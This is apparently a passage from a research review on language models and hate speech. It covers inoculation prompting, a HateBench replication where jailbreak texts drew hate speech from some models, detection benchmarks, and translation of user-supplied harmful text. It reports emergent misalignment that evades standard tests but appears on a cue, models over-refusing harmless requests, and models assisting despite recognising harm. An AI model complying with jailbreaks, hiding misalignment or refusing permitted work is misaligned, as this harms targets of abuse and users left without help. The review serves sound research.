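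This is only indirect evidence about hate speech. The documents describe what AI systems do, and the test tells the model that it is an AI assistant, so the model can apply the descriptions to itself. Hateful forum posts, by contrast, are written by people about people. The test also has the model choose between two actions in situations such as an impending shutdown, which reveals little about whether it would insult someone. The closest equivalent for harmful speech would be to add stories about an AI that stays civil when abused, and nobody in this study tried that.

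Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment during later fine-tuning.

### Asking for the insult during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a way to weaken the effect of bad examples on the assistant's character. They leave the bad answers in the fine-tuning data but change the prompts to ask for those answers. After training, they give the model ordinary prompts again.

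One of their experiments used toxic speech written by people. They took 24,000 posts and replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them, and selected replies that were both persuasive and toxic. The replies had an average harassment score of 0.362 out of 1 on OpenAI's moderation tool. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2 7B to write such replies. For the inoculated versions, they added an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post".

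Four of the five instructions tested made the finished model less toxic than one trained on plain prompts and given a safety instruction only at test time. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation tool, did not. Strongly worded instructions worked better than mild ones, and irrelevant ones such as "Answer in English" did worse. The inoculated models' replies were also slightly more persuasive, so the models had still learned the useful part of the data.

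The calculation with two characters suggests why this works. A polite assistant that follows instructions would also write a mean reply if a user asked for one, so the reply is no longer a sign of a hostile character. In this reference's terms, the instruction turns endorsement into production on request. This method also depends on understanding, because the model must know what a mean reply is to connect it to the instruction. Among the instructions tested on the Reddit data, those that made the model's output more toxic before training tended to protect it better afterwards (correlation 0.69).

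Inoculation did not train the model to be cruel on command in this experiment. When asked for a mean reply, the inoculated model scored lower for harassment than the one trained on plain prompts, and it was no more willing to carry out other harmful requests. However, inoculation did make two of the six models tested across all the experiments more likely to misbehave when asked to.

The protection may also fade with longer training. The Reddit test covered only new posts from the same forum. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies for emergent misalignment hide it instead of removing it, so a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains the right cue.

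## How well do current models recognise harmful speech, and do they act on it?

The models most people use, which have not been fine-tuned to misbehave, recognise explicit hate speech about as well as purpose-built classifiers. They make many more mistakes when a writer only implies the hate, or quotes abuse to answer it. A model that can identify a text as hateful may still translate it or improve its style when a user asks.

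### Nine models write and a tenth judges

HateBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well classifiers detect hate speech written by language models. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with most of the original models and three newer ones. It used three hostile prompts and three positive or neutral ones for each of 34 identity groups. Each of the nine models received every prompt three times unmodified and three times inside each of two jailbreak texts, which gave 16,524 samples. These are the results for six of the models.

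| Model | Hateful | Harmless | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Vicuna | 874 | 761 | 201 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

In the original study, GPT-3.5 produced 1,079 hateful samples and GPT-4 produced 312. The counts seem to have fallen because OpenAI's models now resist the jailbreaks. Only one of the two still worked on GPT-3.5, and neither worked on GPT-4. A newer jailbreak might still get hate speech from the models that produced none, since both jailbreaks come from the original study.

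GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model, labelled the samples because there were too many to label by hand. To check its labels, the researchers also gave it 7,838 samples from the original study that people had labelled. It caught 91.8% of the hateful samples, and 81.7% of those it flagged were hateful. Its F1 score was 0.865, about the same as the 0.864 scored by the best dedicated classifier in the original study.

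GPT-5-mini did better on text about some groups than others. Its F1 score was 0.959 for text about Christians and 0.955 for Mormons, but 0.754 for Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.771 for non-binary people. These gaps may exaggerate the difference in skill, because text about religious groups was more often hateful and F1 tends to be higher when hateful text is more common.

The nine models that wrote the samples did not judge them, and GPT-5-mini did not write any. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model that declines to write hate speech is also good at recognising it, or whether Mistral-Instruct could have recognised the hate in its own output.

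### From benchmarks to real posts

Moderating a real platform is harder than classifying HateBench samples, partly because people write differently from language models. In the replication, OpenAI's current moderation tool had an F1 score of 0.94 on text written by GPT-3.5 but only 0.52 on text written by people. Hate is also much rarer on a platform. It makes up nearly half of the original HateBench samples. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated that it makes up 0.29% of tweets, based on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 that trained native speakers had labelled.

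This rarity makes false alarms a much bigger problem. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 748 of about 4,200 harmless HateBench samples, or 18%. At the same error rates, in 10,000 tweets it would catch about 27 of the 29 hateful ones and also flag nearly 1,800 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because most tweets have nothing to do with identity groups. But when Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on their tweets, it also caught a large share of the hateful ones only by flagging far more harmless ones.

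Dedicated classifiers had the same trouble at every threshold. Among the 0.5% of tweets they scored as most hateful, 38% were offensive but not hateful, containing swearing or aggression not aimed at a protected group. The classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so a moderator who started at the top would find them roughly sixteen times faster than by reading at random. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using software to rank tweets and leaving the decisions to people. The human annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, however, so human review would not settle every case.

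### Hate that depends on background knowledge

Hateful text without slurs varies in what a reader has to know to recognise it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three kinds. "Shallow" comments are openly hateful, such as one that tells Black people to go back to the cotton fields. "Targeted" comments hide their target behind an allusion. The paper's example is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which jokes about enslaved people thrown overboard during the slave trade. "Context-dependent" comments could be innocent in another setting, such as one that calls a woman "brave" for wearing a certain outfit.

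The researchers argue that these comments call for different methods. A model needs facts to interpret the joke about the Atlantic, but looking up facts about the word "brave" would make it more likely to miss the sarcasm. Their system first sorts each comment by type, then classifies it directly, has a language model explain the allusion, or has a group of AI agents infer the missing context. On four collections of English and Chinese comments, methods that added explanations or structured argument generally outperformed GPT-4 and Llama 3 when those models were given a simple prompt and five examples.

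Today's models know much more and reason much better than GPT-4 and Llama 3. But some of the difficulty would remain even for a perfect reasoner, because a moderator who sees only the comment about the outfit doesn't have the information needed to determine its meaning.

### Quoting abuse in order to answer it

Gligorić and colleagues also tested whether models can tell counterspeech, which mentions hateful words, from posts that use them. They gave models hateful statements and expert-written replies, and asked whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it. In a separate test, they asked whether each text was hate speech. The best systems at the time were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

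In 20% of the replies, GPT-4 mistook mention for use, meaning it treated words the writer was only quoting or discussing as the writer's own. It did better when asked directly about hate speech, although all the systems made both kinds of error.

| System | Replies wrongly called hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
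| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4, taught the distinction | 1.6% | 22.4% |

Mistaking mention for use seems to cause some of these errors. GPT-4 wrongly condemned 15.8% of the replies to hate and misinformation that it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had correctly identified as mention. It was also partly reacting to the group under discussion, since it flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people and 0.8% of those that defended migrants.

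If anything, quotation marks made the problem worse. GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the replies to hate that contained them, compared with 7.2% of the others. The difference could be chance, since those percentages imply that only about seven replies had quotation marks, but replies to misinformation showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people use quotation marks to distance themselves from especially severe language.

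The last row of the table shows the results when the prompt included an explanation of the distinction, examples, and an instruction to decide whether the text used or mentioned the language before judging it. This removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms, and GPT-4 missed only slightly more hate. The model evidently had most of the ability it needed but did not apply it by default. Gligorić and colleagues warn that exempting quoted language could also protect people who only pretend to be quoting.

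Small open models still mistake replies that oppose hate for hate itself. *HateCheck* is a suite of 3,728 short test cases, many of which look hateful but are not. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), a version of Llama 3 misclassified 94% of the replies that quote hate in order to oppose it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Llama 3 also misclassified 80% of the replies that referred to hate without quoting it. Its nine most common types of error were all false alarms, so it rarely missed actual hate.

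The strongest models of 2026 may well do much better on quoted abuse, since GPT-4 already did, but none of these studies tests them on it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026) uses HateCheck on four current commercial models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but concentrates on fairness. HateCheck contains 421 sentence templates whose correct label is the same whichever of seven groups they name, and the paper concludes that the models do not measure the same thing for every group.

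### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge, because the same word can express affection or contempt depending on who says it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective API on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. It compared their outputs with labels given to each post by at least five members of the community concerned.

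The systems' agreement with the majority of the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance level. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool beat that, and only with extra definitions in the prompt. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. All the systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, which adds to the burden on speakers whose dialect is already filtered out of pretraining data.

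The definitions also changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Models told that reclaimed slurs express "camaraderie" and "pride" repeated those words in their explanations, and they used other terms from the prompt to justify the opposite verdict. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood a post. Google's ShieldGemma improved greatly when its instructions allowed reclaimed language, but mainly because it became more lenient towards all posts, including derogatory ones.

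This test may be harsher than it looks, because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often does not know. The models were also not the latest, but better reasoning would not reveal who wrote the post.

### Working on someone else's hateful text

A user can give a model a harmful text and ask for something ordinary, such as a translation. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They had an uncensored model answer harmful questions and kept 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, in ten categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. They paired each answer with nine tasks, including translation, summarising, polishing and story writing, and used the same tool to judge whether the tested model's response was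 harmful.

On average, the models gave a harmful response 51% of the time when asked to translate the supplied text, 40% when asked to summarise it and 32% when asked to polish it. The rate was only 7% when they were asked to write new posts on the same topic about an invented ethnic group. The models were much more likely to process harmful material than to write more of it. The next table shows how many of the nine tasks led to a harmful response for an average entry.

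| Supplied text | Average of nine models | Llama 3 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Hate with threats | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Harassment | 1.8 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Harassment with threats | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Graphic violence | 4.8 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Safeguards worked best in the hate category. Newer models were not consistently more cautious: GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 36% of the time across all tasks, compared with 22% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

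Chu and colleagues asked six of the models to check 94 hateful entries for safety before translating them, to find out whether the models had failed to notice the harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful translations of all 94 entries without the check and of 28% with it. The other five models' rates fell below 5% with the check. The models' actions matched their safety verdicts more than 93% of the time. The researchers conclude that models can tell harmful text from harmless text but do not always use that ability.

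This is the most direct evidence here that recognising harmful speech can affect what a model does, because the same model both recognised the harm and acted on it. However, asking for a safety check also hints that the user would accept a refusal. An experimenter could separate the two effects by asking a model to label the text and then translate it whatever the label. The six models tested were also older and did not include GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

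Models do not always refuse requests they recognise as harmful. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) asked open-weight models about seven kinds of wrongdoing, none of them hate speech, and counted how often a model identified the harm as wrong but still gave practical guidance when the question called for it. This happened in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of those about surveillance. One explanation is that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a strong signal of harm need not trigger a refusal. The signal can also be weak. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that models judge a request to be less harmful when it is worded mildly.

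### Is it wrong to translate a hateful text?

Chu and colleagues treat every harmful response as a failure. They compare the models to professional translators, whose international association's code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public interest. Courts have convicted people in cases that involved translating extremist propaganda. A translation gives a hateful text a new audience, and the translator is still responsible even though someone else wrote the original. A model that refuses to write a hateful leaflet but will translate it offers limited protection to the people the leaflet attacks.

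Many people need to read hateful texts to oppose them. A moderator may have to judge a post in an unfamiliar language, and a court may need the exact words of a threat. Journalists, historians and the targets of abuse have similar reasons. These users already have the text, and a faithful translation neither endorses it nor adds to it. Refusing to translate a threat for the person who received it could put them in danger.

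GPT-5.2's higher rate could mean that it is less careful than GPT-4 Turbo, or that it is less inclined to turn away legitimate users. The scoring does not distinguish between these explanations because it does not account for the purpose of the request. An accurate translation of a hateful text is also hateful, so a moderation tool will flag it whether it is meant for a recruiter or a judge.

The case for refusing depends on the task and the material. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous in the hands of anyone who can read them, so translating them increases the danger. The harm in a hateful post depends more on where it appears and who repeats it. Translating or summarising such a post usually helps people understand it, and a model can add a note about what the text is. Polishing hateful text is harder to defend, because it makes the text more persuasive and is of no use to a moderator.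 An average over nine tasks obscures most of these distinctions.

### Can models predict their own refusals?

A model that knows its limits should be able to predict whether it will refuse a request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested this with 300 requests and two paraphrases of each. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from plainly educational to plainly harmful. Each model predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation without its prediction.

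Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Accuracy can hide a bias, because a model that refuses often would score well by always predicting refusal. Gondil therefore also calculated a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero and 84% at about one. A model that guessed would score zero. GPT-5.2's score of 2.4 corresponds to a hit rate of about 85% and a false alarm rate of about 8%, since z(85%) − z(8%) is about 1.0 − (−1.4) = 2.4.

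Llama had a high sensitivity of 3.3 but the lowest accuracy, because it was strongly biased towards predicting that it would refuse. Even for requests that it consistently answered, its predictions were right only 69% of the time.

The Claude models scored 98.9% and 100% on hate speech, while GPT-5.2 scored 82.2%, its lowest score across the ten topics. Gondil suggests that models predict best where their developers have set out a clear policy. That would explain why weapons, a topic with many legitimate uses in history and chemistry, were hard for every model. It would explain GPT-5.2's result only if OpenAI's training set a less clear policy on hate speech than Anthropic's did.

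All the models did worse with requests that they sometimes answered and sometimes refused. For requests that a model refused 20% to 40% of the time, its predictions were right in 56% to 78% of cases. Gondil also found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, and concludes that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But the design makes this result nearly inevitable. A model given three wordings of a request can refuse none, one, two or all of them, so its refusal rate can hardly be near 50%.

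The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and offers something else instead. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed. A correct prediction also does not mean that the refusal was justified, since a model that refused every question about hate speech could predict its refusals perfectly.

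### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything produces no harmful speech, so a low rate of harmful output is a good sign only if the model still helps with harmless requests. GPT-5-nano wrote no hate in the HateBench replication, but it declined 83% of the prompts, even though half of all the prompts were positive or neutral. This could be severe over-refusal, or the model may have answered nearly all the positive or neutral prompts that came without a jailbreak and refused almost everything inside one, which would be a reasonable precaution. The totals fit this milder explanation, since there were only 306 such prompts without a jailbreak and the model gave 315 harmless answers.

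*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together. Another language model classifies each answer as a refusal, a safe answer, or an answer that produces, agrees with or assists something harmful. A model's over-refusal rate depends heavily on the test. Airavata, a model with 7 billion parameters, had a rate of 50% on ToxiGen's statements about minority groups, but below 2% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A developer who checked only XSTest would miss the over-refusal that affects people who write about minorities.

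Models that refuse more are not necessarily safer. On OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, Airavata wrongly refused 40.7% of harmless prompts, about seven times the 5.6% refused by Baichuan2, a model of the same size. Airavata complied with 11.7% of harmful prompts and Baichuan2 with 13.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

Over-refusal can also hinder hate speech detection. Developers can improve a classifier by having a language model paraphrase hateful examples, so that the classifier learns from more varied wording. In their work on implicit hate, Wang and colleagues note that models often refuse to write these paraphrases, which leaves gaps in the training data.
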